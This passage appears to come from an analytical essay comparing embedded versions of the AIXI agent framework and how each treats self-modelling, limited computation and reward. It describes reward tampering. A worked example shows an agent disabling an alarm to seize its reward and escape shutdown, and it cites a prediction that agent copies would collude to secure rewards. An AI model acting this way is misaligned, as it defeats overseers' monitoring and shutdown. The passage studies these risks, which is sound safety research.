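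The agent's boundary can disappear after the first step. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and later contents πₜ may be only the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. Orseau and Ring say the framework raises questions about what an agent is and when it dies, but they do not answer them. Finding the best program also requires a good model ρ of the universe, which they say we lack. Wyeth and Hutter complain that the framework assumes too little. Their complaint is reasonable, because the framework has no counterpart to AIXI's theorems about learning.

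*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* adds results about learning with limited resources, which it says Orseau and Ring did not consider. It places a finite agent inside an environment such as the Game of Life and measures how well the agent can keep adapting. This measure, *interactivity*, is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. In its experiments, ordinary deep neural networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear networks sustained more as they grew.

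### How far this solves the problem

Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI cannot consider itself or other AIXI agents part of its environment, and that both problems "have been addressed" by *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter are more cautious about the closely related reflective AIXI. They call its unlimited computation a serious limitation and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

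Wyeth and Hutter also co-wrote Genewein and colleagues' paper, and the two accounts are compatible. The new theory lets agents form consistent beliefs about themselves and each other. But an agent that can already calculate everything it needs has little to gain from a faster processor or a more efficient program, so the theory is little help in predicting when it would build one.

Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computation. He considered a version in which AIXI sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoning program, but concluded that AIXI is too powerful for this to be interesting, since it would never need a calculator or notes. He also points out that every agent inside a computationally limited universe is itself limited, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing". He thinks a full theory of embedded agents is a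 lot to ask for, because it would amount to a theory of how to design superintelligence.

I would put more weight on this gap than Genewein and colleagues do.

### Where the reward comes from

Most of these agents still receive their reward as a number:

| Version | Later actions | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | Predicted | Received reward |
| Joint AIXI | Planned | Received reward |
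| Reflective AIXI | Planned | Received reward |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Predicted | Received reward |
| Embedded universal agents | Planned or predicted | Received reward |
| Space-time embedded agents | Computed by the environment | A utility function that the designers choose |
| Interactivity-seeking agents | Computed by the environment | Interactivity, with external reward optional |

In the first five versions, the reward is part of the percept, so the agent still has an incentive to seize control of the source of the reward. A more accurate model of its own hardware could help the agent find the memory cell that holds the reward.

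Some kinds of tampering could be less attractive to an agent that predicts its later actions than to one that plans them. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by working. To control its reward, it must spend one step disabling an alarm, which earns nothing, and then set the reward to 1 for each of the remaining 99 steps. If it stops halfway, people shut it down. An agent that plans its later actions expects 99 from tampering and 60 from working, so it disables the alarm. If it instead predicts its later actions, it does so only if it thinks it is more than about 61% likely to finish. This protection is weak because the agent may become more confident that it will finish as it sees itself complete other plans. The protection also disappears if a single action is enough to fix the reward at 1.

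Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI would be easier to analyse because it has a separate model of its own policy. People might be able to inspect this model to check whether the agent expects to tamper with its reward signal. This advantage disappears if the self-model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Agents that cooperate with their copies could also be worse at guarding each other. Cohen expected equally powerful reward-seeking agents to work together to secure their rewards. If an agent takes its own willingness to do so as evidence that its copy is willing too, it has another reason to cooperate.

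Whether a space-time embedded agent gains by changing a number stored in its memory depends on its utility function. If the function reads that number, the best initial program sets it to its maximum and protects it. If the function counts the live cells in the whole Game of Life grid, changing the number achieves nothing. The designers can write this second function because they know what the grid consists of, but a function for a clean floor or a satisfied owner would have to identify which states of the physical world count as one.
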